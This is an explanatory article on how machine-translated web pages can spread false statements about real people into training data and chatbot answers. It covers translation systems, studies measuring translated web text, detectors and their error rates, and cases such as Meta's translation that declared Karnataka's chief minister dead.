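# Machine-translated web text and false statements about real people

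## What is machine-translated web text, and how can it mislead about a person?

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software. Machine-translated web text is text on the public web that was produced this way, including product listings, forum posts, patents, encyclopedia articles and advertising pages. These pages are not necessarily labeled as translations. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, concluded that machine-translated pages make up a large fraction of everything online in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training software. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from web text, including these translated pages.

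An invented example shows how a mistranslation could harm someone. An Estonian local newspaper prints the sentence "Accountant Maret Oskala reported the club treasurer to the police for theft." A translation program reverses the roles and produces "The club treasurer reported accountant Maret Oskala to the police for theft." The English is grammatical and the name is correct, but the sentence now says that Oskala was accused of theft, when she was the one who reported it.

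An entity is a particular named thing in the world, here usually a person, such as Oskala. An entity claim is a statement that can be true or false of a named person, such as a claim about their job, a crime or a publication. Misattribution means assigning a fact, act, work or quote to the wrong person. The English sentence about Oskala contains two misattributions, because it attributes the suspected theft to her and attributes her police report to the treasurer.

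No known study has followed one error like this from a web page, through a model's training, to a chatbot's answer. Researchers have studied the separate steps, some of them closely, but the connections between them are often inferred.

### Three generations of software

Google Translate has run on each generation in turn. It used statistical methods at its launch in 2006, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, according to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. (Before the statistical systems, linguists wrote translation rules by hand, which was costly and carried over badly from one language to another.)

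The usual kind of statistical translator is phrase-based. It uses large collections of human translations to learn how often a phrase in one language corresponds to a phrase in another. To translate new text, it splits each sentence into short runs of words, looks up likely translations of each run, and joins them in an order that reads well according to counts of how often words and short phrases occur in the target language. Those counts cover only a few words at a time, so when a name and its verb are further apart, little in the system keeps them correctly linked.

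A neural translator replaces the separate stages with a single network. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe the one that Google put into service. An encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, which are rows of numbers. A decoder then writes the translation one symbol at a time, and an attention mechanism lets it draw on different parts of the source at each step. If X is the source sentence and y₁ to yₙ are the symbols of the translation Y, the network estimates

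P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

so each symbol depends on the whole source sentence and on everything the decoder has written so far.

In a side-by-side human evaluation on simple, isolated sentences, the neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based one. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), for which annotators marked errors by hand, found a 54% reduction. That still leaves at least two-fifths of the old errors. Neural systems also had trouble with rare words, which matters for text about people because most rare words are names or numbers, as Wu and colleagues note. Names can often be copied unchanged, but not when they have to change script. Wu and colleagues' system breaks rare words into smaller pieces and translates those. Neural systems also sometimes dropped part of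 a sentence.

General-purpose language models have since become the best translation systems. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests systems on fresh texts. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems, most of which used language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, and human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. The best systems still had difficulty with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, gender. A gender error can turn "he" into "she" in a text about a person. Methods have since become more elaborate. For the 2026 contest, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a model draft and refine candidate translations, then had models compare them in pairs and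 vote. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes an earlier test set, WMT24++, as mostly "solved" by the leading systems, though the 2026 set is considerably harder.

Someone who publishes a translation today can therefore get a very good one. Not everyone does, because statistical systems are still used for some language pairs with little training text, according to *Implementation of Machine Translation for the Uzbek Language Based on Transformer Models* (2026). Better software also doesn't improve the pages already online. Thompson and colleagues point out that free translation has been available on the web since late 1997. Site owners have been publishing its output ever since, using whatever system was current, and much of that text is probably very poor by modern standards.

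Training sets preserve old pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked up when the Internet Archive first recorded a random million addresses from C4, a widely used training set that dates from April 2019. They estimate that 92% of the pages came from 2011 to 2019, with a tail of pages 10 to 20 years old. Any machine translation on the pages from before 2016 almost certainly came from phrase-based software or something older.

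### Who publishes translated pages

Yao reports that people translate about a trillion words a month with Google's tools. Much of that is travellers and language learners reading menus and messages, and it never becomes a web page. People usually publish translations on the web because someone gains from it.

Thompson and colleagues took 100 short English sentences that recur in many languages and searched for their origins. The vast majority came from articles that needed little expertise or effort, such as pieces on deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of being a translation, so they infer that someone wrote the articles in English and used software to translate them into many other languages, probably to earn advertising revenue. They call this a limited investigation. Advice for boat owners seldom names anyone, so the most common kind of mass-translated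 page may not be the most dangerous for a person's reputation. News is more likely to name people, and it made up 9.5% of the English sentences that appear in eight or more languages.

Shops translate their text to sell abroad. In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found that exports on eBay rose by 10.9% when the platform introduced a new translation system. One of the researchers told MIT News that this matched the effect of making the world 26% smaller. Gains of that size give shops a strong reason to accept imperfect translations.

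Social platforms have a similar incentive, and their users often write about named people. Reddit began with French translations. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Google was indexing the machine-translated pages and that they were attracting new users, according to the translation-industry outlet Slator. In September 2024 Reddit began extending the feature to more than 35 countries, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that the translated posts would become more visible in search results. Facebook also offers translations of posts. *Trust tech translation?* (Holderness, 2026) reports a case in which a Welsh story, by one user's account, described two farmers shearing sheep for 24 hours for charity. In Facebook's English translation, they completed an "ethnic harvesting challenge" in memory of "two of the victims". Translations that appear only on a reader's screen may never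 enter a training set, but indexed pages like Reddit's are much easier to collect.

Some machine-translated text comes from well-meaning volunteers. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports an estimate by volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia, based on their impressions rather than a count, that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Newer software also makes errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes paid contributors whose AI translations swapped sources, added unsourced sentences or drew whole paragraphs from unrelated material. Wikipedia's editors restricted some of those contributors in response.

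### From the page to the answer

Suppose a news site runs the Estonian report about Oskala through translation software and posts the English version. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the text it finds, then copies the English page like any other. Unless the site has linked to the Estonian article, nothing in the saved copy connects the two. Common Crawl, a free public archive from which many training sets come, releases its crawls as monthly snapshots, each typically holding terabytes of text.

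Raw crawls contain a lot of junk, so people who build training sets filter them. C4 is an old example, but Dodge and colleagues documented it unusually well. Its makers took the April 2019 snapshot and kept pages that a language detector rated as English with a probability of at least 0.99. They deleted lines that had fewer than three words or lacked closing punctuation. They also removed pages that had fewer than five sentences, contained placeholder text or included any word from a list of obscenities. This filtering cut the English part of the snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion.

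These rules all concern the form of the text. The reversed sentence about Oskala would pass because it is in English, is long enough and ends with a full stop. C4 was meant to contain only natural English, but translations got through on a large scale. The website that contributed the most text to C4 is patents.google.com, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in the set came from offices that require a language other than English. That figure is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because some offices also accept translations from the applicant. For some older patents, software first had to read a scanned page, which introduced errors before translation began. There is therefore good evidence, at least for patents, that machine-translated text ends up in training sets.

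Where native text is scarce, some model builders translate English text themselves, instead of collecting translations from the web, and train on the result. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier work on Arabic and Indic languages in which models trained this way performed on a par with models trained on native text. Such general performance scores are weak evidence that the translations preserved each person's name and actions. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) comes with a set of models trained on translated text and a warning that their data, though filtered, may still contain biased or otherwise problematic content.

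The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. The arithmetic is close to that of the neural translator above, but without the source sentence X. The model estimates how probable each token is given the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This calculation doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so if the English page has the treasurer reporting Oskala, training makes that wording a little more likely.

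Repetition in the training data can add to the effect. Thompson and colleagues note that model builders often include high-quality sources, such as books and Wikipedia, several times. If a builder does this with a small-language Wikipedia full of uncorrected translations, the model trains on the mistakes repeatedly.

A sentence can also pass almost unchanged from training text into a model's answer. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the test sentences of two collections that researchers use to probe models for factual knowledge, and found 4.6% of one and 5.7% of the other there word for word. They observe that a model trained on C4 could get those items right simply by retrieving the matching sentence. A model could retrieve a false sentence in the same way, but their finding concerns correct facts and does not measure how often models reproduce false statements.

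After pretraining, developers train the model further to behave as an assistant. When a user asks it about Oskala, it may answer from what it learned in training. Many chatbots can also search the web first and add the pages they find to the model's input.

### One false answer, three causes

A user asks a chatbot how Maret Oskala came to police attention, and the chatbot answers that a club treasurer reported her for theft. At least three histories could have led to that answer.

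In one case, the model reproduces a reversed sentence from its training text. The error is in the data, so the most direct remedy is to fix the data. Developers can try to detect and remove translated pages, or record each text's provenance (where it came from and, if it is a translation, what it was translated from) so that someone can check it against the original. Training the model to express doubt may do less good here, because a false sentence it has learned well can be hard to distinguish internally from a true one.

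Alternatively, the training text may have contained nothing about Oskala, and the model produced a guess because it still had to generate some next word. A question that mentions the police makes a crime a likely answer, and theft is a common crime. This would be a hallucination in the plainest sense, meaning fluent output that neither a source nor the facts support. Deleting bad translations of the Oskala story would then change nothing, since the model never had the story. Better calibration would help, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. So would abstention, meaning that it declines to answer or says that it lacks the information. Thompson and colleagues do suggest that training on inaccurate translations could make models hallucinate more in general, but they did not train a model to test this.

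The chatbot may also have searched the web, found an accurate report and summarized it incorrectly, swapping the accountant and the treasurer. Removing the bad translation from the training data would not have prevented this mistake, and the chatbot had no need to abstain, because the correct information was in the retrieved report. A person or a second program can catch such errors by checking each claim in the answer against the retrieved page.

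That check misses the error if the search brings up the mistranslated page and the chatbot summarises it faithfully, because the answer and the page agree and both are wrong. Only the Estonian original or an independent account of the affair would reveal the mistake. An old translation can therefore mislead a user today even if no model ever trained on it.

An investigator cannot tell from the wording of the false answer what caused it, and needs the training text and a log of the pages the chatbot retrieved. Outsiders often have neither. Dodge and colleagues could examine C4 because anyone with a few thousand dollars could rebuild it, but the makers of similar datasets had not released theirs.

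## How much of the web is machine-translated, and how well can it be detected?

Nobody has measured what share of the whole web is machine-translated. The broadest evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that have at least one translation elsewhere on the web. The sentences come from Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020, so they predate ChatGPT. Newer audits give more detail about where each page came from, but each covers only one language.

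### Counting sentences that have translations

The study began with an observation by native speakers of low-resource languages. Mehak Dhaliwal, who worked on the study as an intern at Amazon, said these colleagues thought much of the internet in their native languages looked machine-translated, according to Vice's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*.

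To test this, Thompson and colleagues needed to know which sentences on the web are translations of each other. They used CCMatrix, a very large collection of matching sentence pairs. Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues built a first version from ten crawls in 38 languages (*CCMatrix*, 2019). Thompson and colleagues worked with a later version that covers 32 crawls and 90 languages.

Schwenk and colleagues first cleaned the crawls. They removed repeated paragraphs, which made up as much as 70% of the raw text, and sorted the documents by language. They then trained a language model on Wikipedia and kept only the documents it could predict well, because text very unlike Wikipedia is often junk. This stage probably removed some of the worst machine translations.

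Next, a program called LASER converted each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers. LASER learned from translations between many languages, and it gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, whatever language they are in. The cosine of two lists measures how similar they are, with 1 as the maximum. A fixed cut-off works badly, since some sentences resemble a great many others. Schwenk and colleagues therefore compare the similarity of a pair with how similar each sentence is to its nearest neighbors:

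margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) ÷ ½[a(x) + a(y)]

Here a(x) is the average similarity between sentence x and the 16 sentences closest to it in the other language, and a(y) is the same average for sentence y. Pairs that include English needed a margin above 1.06, meaning their similarity had to be more than 6% above the neighbors' average.

This search ignores which page a sentence came from. It can find a translation on an unrelated site, but it can also match a stock phrase with a sentence that somebody wrote independently in another language.

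Thompson and colleagues sorted 10.9 billion sentence pairs into groups, starting with the highest margin. If neither sentence was in a group yet, the pair started a new one. If one already was, the other joined it. For example, the English "hello" pairs with the Spanish "hola" and the Portuguese "olá", so all three end up in the same group. The researchers then kept one sentence per language in each group, because the others mostly differed in punctuation or capital letters. This left 6.38 billion sentences in 2.19 billion groups. A sentence is multi-way parallel if its group covers three or more languages.

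The groups differ consistently with the number of languages they cover:

| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Average quality score | Average length in English (characters) | Share of English sentences on conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
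| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

The quality scores come from CometQE, a model trained on human ratings of translations. It scores a translation against its source sentence, without a human translation for comparison. Thompson and colleagues ran it on a million sentence pairs for each of eight translation directions, such as German to French. Quality fell in all eight as the number of languages rose. The drop was largest from Chinese to English, from 75.4 to 66.6, and smallest from Japanese to English, from 71.9 to 68.6. Sentence length can affect the score, so they also compared sentences of similar length, and the differences remained.

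From this decline they infer that software produced most of the translations in the large groups. The inference is indirect, because nobody labeled any of the sentences as human or machine work, and CometQE may be less accurate on web text than on the contest data it was trained on. Two other observations support it. Sentences in large groups have higher LASER margins, and on test data from 2022, LASER rated machine translations about 2.8% closer to their sources than human translations, on average. The developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, also told the researchers that in low-resource languages supported by popular translators, simple rules for removing the output of common website translation plug-ins delete most of what ParaCrawl collects. The evidence is therefore good for groups of eight or more languages but much weaker for groups of two, which could contain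 plenty of human work.

The subject matter also changes with the number of languages a sentence appears in. When professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences into 20 topics, conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. Several topics in which named people often appear became rarer: law and government fell from 7.2% to 4.8%, business and finance from 10.6% to 6.6%, and books, arts and entertainment from 8.0% to 5.4%. But topic is only a rough guide to whether a sentence names someone. The linguists' instructions, for example, classify a sentence about a warrior called Aiden as conversation and opinion. Thompson and colleagues did not count names, so their data cannot show how many of these sentences make a claim about a real person.

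### What the 57.1% figure means

Adding up the last three rows of the table gives the study's best-known number, 57.1%, which is the share of sentences that appear in three or more languages. The study's collection includes only sentences that have a translation, 6.38 billion in total, so 57.1% is not a share of all sentences on the web.

Thompson and colleagues also compared their collection with all the sentences in the cleaned crawls, for the 54 languages where they knew the total. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation. The share of English sentences that appear in three or more languages must be even smaller.

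Even the 9.4% doesn't measure how much of the English is machine-translated. The groups don't show which sentence is the original, so if someone writes an article in English and machine-translates it into ten languages, the English sentences are included in the 9.4% too. The method also misses translations whose originals are not in the crawl.

Press coverage soon lost these distinctions. In January 2024 Vice reported that "over half of the sentences on the web" had been translated into two or more languages, although the same article later tied the 57.1% figure to the researchers' collection. Futurism picked up the story from Vice and applied the figure to "all of the sentences on the internet", according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Huge Proportion of Internet Is AI-Generated Slime, Researchers Find*. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Machine-Translated Web* described the collection correctly but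 said that 57.1% of its sentences resulted from AI translation, when that figure also includes original sentences and human translations.

Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* made both mistakes and a third, which was to treat the study as evidence about AI-generated text. It said the study suggested that 57% of online content was either AI-generated or translated by AI, and linked this to worries about models training on other models' output. But the crawls ended more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so very little of the text can have been written by chatbots.

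The study's conclusion about small languages is stronger than its conclusion about English, but it got less attention. In the ten languages with the most text, the average sentence in the collection belongs to a group of translations in 4.0 languages. In the ten with the least, the average is 8.6. Most translated sentences in languages with little text are therefore in the groups that look most like software output. In the smaller languages for which the researchers knew the total number of sentences, a large fraction of all sentences had a translation. These findings suggest that much of the web in those languages is machine-translated, but they don't provide a percentage. The researchers had no total for the 36 smallest languages in the study, and the study didn't cover languages that no translation software supported.

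Common Crawl finds pages by following links, and multilingual sites often link to their own translations, so the crawl may contain too many translated pages, which would raise the estimates. LASER misses more matches in low-resource languages, which lowers the estimates. The age of the data is harder to allow for, because site owners have kept publishing translations since February 2020. Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public collection on which to repeat the analysis.

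### Yiddish and the small Wikipedias

For a single language, researchers can look at the websites themselves. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) did this in *MAMELOSHNLM* for Yiddish, which has about a million speakers. They were building a Yiddish language model and wanted to know whether they could use mC4, a training set of 101 languages built from Common Crawl. mC4 labels 143,708 pages from 7,621 websites as Yiddish.

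Of those pages, 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources, such as newspapers and discussion forums. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine-translated. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script as Yiddish. The remaining 6.2% were a mixture of short fragments, multilingual pages and small sites that the researchers had not catalogued. Without the Hebrew pages, the machine-translated share rises to at least 38%.

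Katz and colleagues found the translations mainly through web addresses. A site that software has translated into dozens of languages often puts a language code, such as "yi" for Yiddish, in the address of each version. But a real newspaper can have a Yiddish section with a similar address, as the *Forward* does. To tell the two apart, the researchers counted how many language editions of 50 suspected sites and 50 native ones appeared in Common Crawl. The suspected sites averaged 25 editions, and the native ones averaged fewer than one.

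They also read sample pages and inspected several hundred sites. Most of the sites suspected of machine translation offered gambling, games, pornography or mass-produced articles. Native Yiddish speakers today live mainly in Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, which are very unlikely to publish such material or be its audience. The vocabulary was further evidence of machine translation. Yiddish takes many words from Hebrew and Aramaic, and these made up 10.2% of the content words on pages from native sources but only 3.6% on the suspected translations. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the web address.

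The method can still misclassify pages. For example, some governments publish in many languages, and a few of their Yiddish pages are genuine. The 6.2% left unsorted could belong to either group, so Katz and colleagues treat the native and machine-translated shares as minimums. Yiddish is also an unusually easy case, because a gambling page is more suspicious in Yiddish than in Swahili.

The Hebrew pages are part of an older problem with language-identification software, which Thompson and colleagues note is unreliable for low-resource languages. They cite *Quality at a Glance*, a 2022 audit of multilingual web datasets by Kreutzer and colleagues. Anyone who trains a model on the "Yiddish" part of mC4 without checking it would get a lot of both Hebrew and translated spam.

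Small Wikipedia editions may matter more for claims about people, since encyclopedias contain many biographies. MIT Technology Review, which collected the African volunteers' estimates, also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada. It estimates that more than two-thirds of the pages with more than several sentences include machine-translated portions. An audit is better evidence than an impression, but the figure includes pages that are only partly machine-translated, so the share of machine-translated text could be much lower.

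Model builders rely heavily on these editions. Wikipedia made up more than half of the training data for AI models that translated some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona, according to a 2020 estimate reported by MIT Technology Review. In 2022 a German research team found 27 under-resourced languages in which Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text. Errors can circulate because translation software learns from a poor Wikipedia edition, and people then use that software to add pages to the same edition.

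A bad Wikipedia edition could also weaken the filters meant to protect training data. CCMatrix's cleaning step keeps documents that resemble Wikipedia. If a language's Wikipedia is mostly machine-translated, this kind of filter could select machine translation over native writing.

### AI-written text is a different quantity

Recent counts of AI-written pages are easily confused with counts of machine-translated pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019.

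"AI-generated text" here means text that a language model wrote or revised. The definition covers an original English article written by a chatbot, but not a page that phrase-based software translated in 2012. A page that Gemini translated might fit, so AI-generated and machine-translated text probably overlap, but the estimate doesn't separate translations from other AI text.

Visokay and colleagues' correction for detector errors makes the difference larger. They assume that almost no pages before 2022 contained AI text, and use those pages to work out how often the detectors raise false alarms. If a detector mistakes ordinary machine translation for chatbot writing, it will do so on the old pages too, and the correction will treat those results as false alarms.

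Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on pages in other languages, whereas the share of text that is translated is highest in languages with little text of their own. The share of AI text has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, and AI text is most common on sites that few other sites link to.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* reports a lower figure, finding signs of AI writing on 9% of English-language pages from June 2026. Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew reported the share flagged by a single detector and did not correct for the detector's errors. Neither figure is an estimate of how much of the web is machine-translated.

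### Ways to detect a translation

A builder who wants to remove or label translated text can look for parallel copies, as Thompson and colleagues did. They suggest that the number of languages in which a sentence appears could help filter low-quality translations out of training data, especially in low-resource languages. This works best for mass-produced pages. The English report about Maret Oskala, the accountant in the invented example, has a single Estonian original, so it would be in a group of two languages at most, and human translations are also common in such groups. Parallel copies also don't show which version came first, and deleting the whole group would delete the original.

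Web addresses and traces of translation plug-ins are easy to check, and the Yiddish audit shows how much machine translation checking them can detect. But this method depends on what the publisher leaves visible. If an editor pastes a translation into an ordinary article page, the address may not reveal it.

To check a text by round-trip translation, a program translates it into another language and back, then measures how much the result resembles the starting text. A close match suggests machine translation, presumably because software tends to choose the same wordings again. Researchers developed the method because detectors trained on the output of one translator do worse on the output of others. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, note as drawbacks that the method needs access to translation software for every text it checks and that researchers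 have tested it mainly on languages with plenty of text.

The remaining approach is to have a model judge the wording directly. Yemanberhan and colleagues tested this on English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans. Their detectors saw the translated text without its source, as is usual when filtering a web crawl. Some were chatbot models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) given instructions but no special training. The others were classifiers, smaller models trained for this one task.

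The researchers trained the English and Spanish classifiers on 60,000 human-translated sentences from European Union legislation and 60,000 translations of the same source sentences by four freely available systems. Because the source sentences were the same, a classifier could not tell human from machine translations by topic. The English tests used legislation, medical text and conversation, and also included translations by the three chatbot models, whose output was not in the training data.

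The results consist mainly of two numbers. Human recall is the share of human translations that a detector correctly labels as human, and MT recall is the share of machine translations that it correctly labels as machine. A detector that labels everything "human" has perfect human recall and an MT recall of zero.

The chatbot models missed most of the machine-translated English text. Claude Opus 4 had a human recall of 0.90 and an MT recall of 0.16 on English medical text, and 0.74 and 0.23 on English legislation. The other two models did no better. All three did better in Spanish, with MT recall between 0.56 and 0.60. Showing them six labeled examples first did not reliably help, and it made them worse in Spanish. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better detectors. But newer models also translate better, which could make their output harder to detect.

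### How often a flag is right

Recall alone doesn't show how far to trust a detector when it flags a text as machine-translated. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common machine translation is among the texts it checks. If p is the base rate, m is the MT recall and h is the human recall, then

share of flags that are right = p × m ÷ [p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − h)]

Suppose a builder has a million English texts, of which 10% are machine-translated, and Claude Opus 4 performs as it did on legislation. It would flag 23,000 of the 100,000 machine translations (23%) and wrongly flag 234,000 of the 900,000 human texts (26%). Only about 9% of the 257,000 flagged texts would be machine-translated, slightly less than the 10% expected from picking texts at random.

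Deleting the flagged texts would remove 234,000 human texts and slightly raise the machine-translated share of the remainder, to 10.4%.

Trained classifiers do much better. The best one on English legislation, mDeBERTa reading passages of up to 300 tokens, caught 94% of the output of translators it had seen in training and 85% of the output of the three it had not, or about 90% overall. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on human and machine-translated text, was 0.80, which implies that it correctly identified about 70% of human texts. On the same million texts, it would flag 90,000 machine translations and 270,000 human texts, so a quarter of its flags would be correct.

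That is too unreliable to justify telling a particular publisher that a page is machine-translated. The classifier could still be useful as a filter, because only 1.6% of the remaining texts would be machine translations. It would also remove 30% of the human texts, which might be acceptable for English but probably not for Yiddish. Its flags are more reliable when a larger share of the texts is machine-translated. If half were, as may be the case in some small languages, three-quarters of this classifier's flags would be right, though Claude Opus 4 would still be right less than half the time.

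These calculations optimistically assume that detectors do as well on the open web as they did in the tests. The classifiers did best on familiar material. The highest score in the study, 0.97 for Afrikaans, came from a test that used only translators the classifier had trained on. On single sentences of English medical text, which the classifiers had not trained on, their balanced accuracy was 0.52 and 0.51, barely better than chance (0.50). Passages of two to five sentences raised this to 0.74 for mDeBERTa and 0.86 for the other classifier, XLM-R. On English legislation, however, longer passages lowered XLM-R's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.66.

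The "human" texts in these tests were also all human translations, whereas most pages in a web crawl are not translations. Yemanberhan and colleagues did not test how often the detectors would flag an article originally written in English. Some of the supposedly human translations may also have been machine output that a person corrected, which would make the difference between human and machine translation less clear in the test data.

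Several of the detectors have the most trouble catching good translations. Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted the machine translations into three levels of quality, using an automatic score that compares each one with its source and a human translation. Claude Opus 4, after seeing examples, flagged 46% of the low-quality group but only 17% of the high-quality one. On longer passages, mDeBERTa caught 88% of the low-quality group and 55% of the high-quality one. The classifiers that judged single sentences caught about the same share at every level, so they must have relied on something other than poor quality.

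A filter that mostly removes bad translations helps somewhat, since those presumably contain the most errors. But the translations it leaves are fluent, which makes a wrong name or a reversed accusation harder for a reader to notice. Even a filter that detected machine translations perfectly would remove accurate reports about people along with false ones, because it wouldn't check whether they were true.

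Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by building their own collection instead of filtering mC4. It contains 915 million Yiddish words from nine sources they knew, including newspapers, forums and Wikipedia. About 723 million of the words come from more than 12,000 scanned books in the digital library of the Yiddish Book Center.

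## How does machine translation change names and who did what?

A translated sentence about a person has to get the name right and connect it to the right action. Researchers have mostly measured the names, because a program can check a name against a list. Mistakes about who did what are harder to count and can do more harm. In the invented report about Maret Oskala, the software copied her name correctly but made her the suspect in a theft she had reported.

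### Names translated as ordinary words

Translation software can copy a name, spell out its sounds, use its established form in the other language or translate its meaning, and the right choice depends on the name. The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il Giovane Holden*. A word-for-word translation of an Italian question about its plot would refer to "The Young Holden", as Conia, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, and although that is grammatical English, no English book has that title.

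It isn't always obvious to people either whether to translate a name or spell out its sounds. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) describes a South Azerbaijani translation in which "Black Beauty", the name of a racing car, was translated literally as *qara gözəl*. The annotator who rechecked it would have spelled out the English sounds.

Most modern people's names stay the same in translation, at least between languages that share an alphabet, but the names of rulers and saints often change. The fifteenth-century duchess Mary of Burgundy is Maria di Borgogna in Italian, so software that copies her English name makes a mistake, although copying "Mary Smith" would be correct. The software needs some information about the person to choose correctly.

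The best-known garbled name is that of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who visited Myanmar in January 2020. The official Facebook page of the country's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, posted about the visit in Burmese, and Facebook translated his name into English as "Mr Shithole", the news site Global Voices reported. Google Translate got the name right. Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct the error. It apologized and switched off its Burmese-to-English translation while it looked for the cause.

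Facebook's system may have made this mistake because it had rarely or never seen Xi's name in Burmese and built an English word out of the pieces. Readers caught it because Xi is famous and the word was obscene. If the software had given an unknown official a wrong but ordinary surname, probably nobody would have noticed.

### One person with two names, two people with one

When two languages use different scripts, software usually has to transliterate a name, which means writing its sounds in the other script. English spelling makes this difficult. *Languages Still Left Behind* gives the example of Aldwych, a place in London whose name ends like "witch". A Japanese benchmark translation spelled it *arudowikku*, with a "k" sound at the end.

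Even careful transliteration can make one person look like several. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a scheme for marking translation errors, includes a Russian headline that spells the actress Rachel Brosnahan's first name Рэйчел, which Russian writers also spell Рейчел. A search for one spelling can miss pages that use the other, and software that translates those pages back into English may not always produce "Rachel". The scheme usually treats an error in a European name as minor if the person is still recognizable. That is reasonable for a well-known actress, but not for someone the reader has never heard of and so can't recognize.

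Transliteration can also make different people's names identical. The Chinese surnames 张 and 章 are different, but the standard spelling of both in Roman letters is Zhang, and many given names coincide in the same way. An English page about a fraud conviction and another about a medical discovery may both name a "Zhang Wei" even though the Chinese originals name two people whose names are written differently. Both translations are correct, but a language model trained on the two pages can distinguish the people only by context.

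Keeping the original characters beside the name would preserve the difference. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) treats this as a harmless variation, for example "Zi Lu (子路)" for a disciple of Confucius. Identifiers, such as a database number for each person, let computers make the same distinction. Matching names in older texts is a research problem of its own, and *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) offers a benchmark for reconciling historical names from the Mongol world.

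### How a translation declared a chief minister dead

On July 15, 2025, Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute in Kannada to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had died the day before. Meta translated it automatically. The English began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B", according to Yasmin (2025), in *Meta apologises for wrong translation that declared Indian chief minister dead*. In a second fragment, someone takes "darshan" (a reverent viewing) of her body and pays "his last respects".

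News reports quoted only the English, so the exact Kannada wording is uncertain. But the order of the English pieces fits Kannada grammar closely enough to suggest what happened. Kannada puts a descriptive clause before its noun, so "the actress who passed away yesterday" has the order "yesterday passed-away actress". The main verb comes at the end of the sentence. This table gives a likely reconstruction in English words, not a gloss of the original post:

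| Piece, in the likely Kannada order | What it should mean | What Meta's English did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Minister Siddaramaiah | The person who paid his respects | Made him the person who died |
| yesterday passed-away | Describes the actress | Attached it to Siddaramaiah |
| multilingual star, senior actress B. Sarojadevi's body | What he went to see | Broke it in two after "B" |
| viewed, and last respects paid | What Siddaramaiah did | Left it without a subject |

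Siddaramaiah's name probably stood right before the words for "yesterday passed-away", and the software joined the two, as English word order would suggest. The actress's initial may have made things worse. NDTV's *Meta Apologises After Facebook's Auto-Translation Declared Siddaramaiah Dead* quotes a version in which a new sentence starts right after "B.", as if the software had mistaken the full stop for the end of a sentence. That break separated Siddaramaiah from the verbs describing what he did.

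Meta said on Thursday that it had fixed the problem, but the new versions were wrong too. On Facebook, the actress was now the one who had died, but the next sentence began with "I" and ended with "paid his last respects", so it was unclear whose respects they were. The Instagram version was worse: "senior actress B Sarojadevi who passed away yesterday, paid his last respects". There the dead woman performs the tribute, and Siddaramaiah is missing altogether. That translation was still online on Friday, according to a CNN report by Orie, in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*. (CNN places the original false announcement on Instagram, while the other two reports place it on Facebook.)

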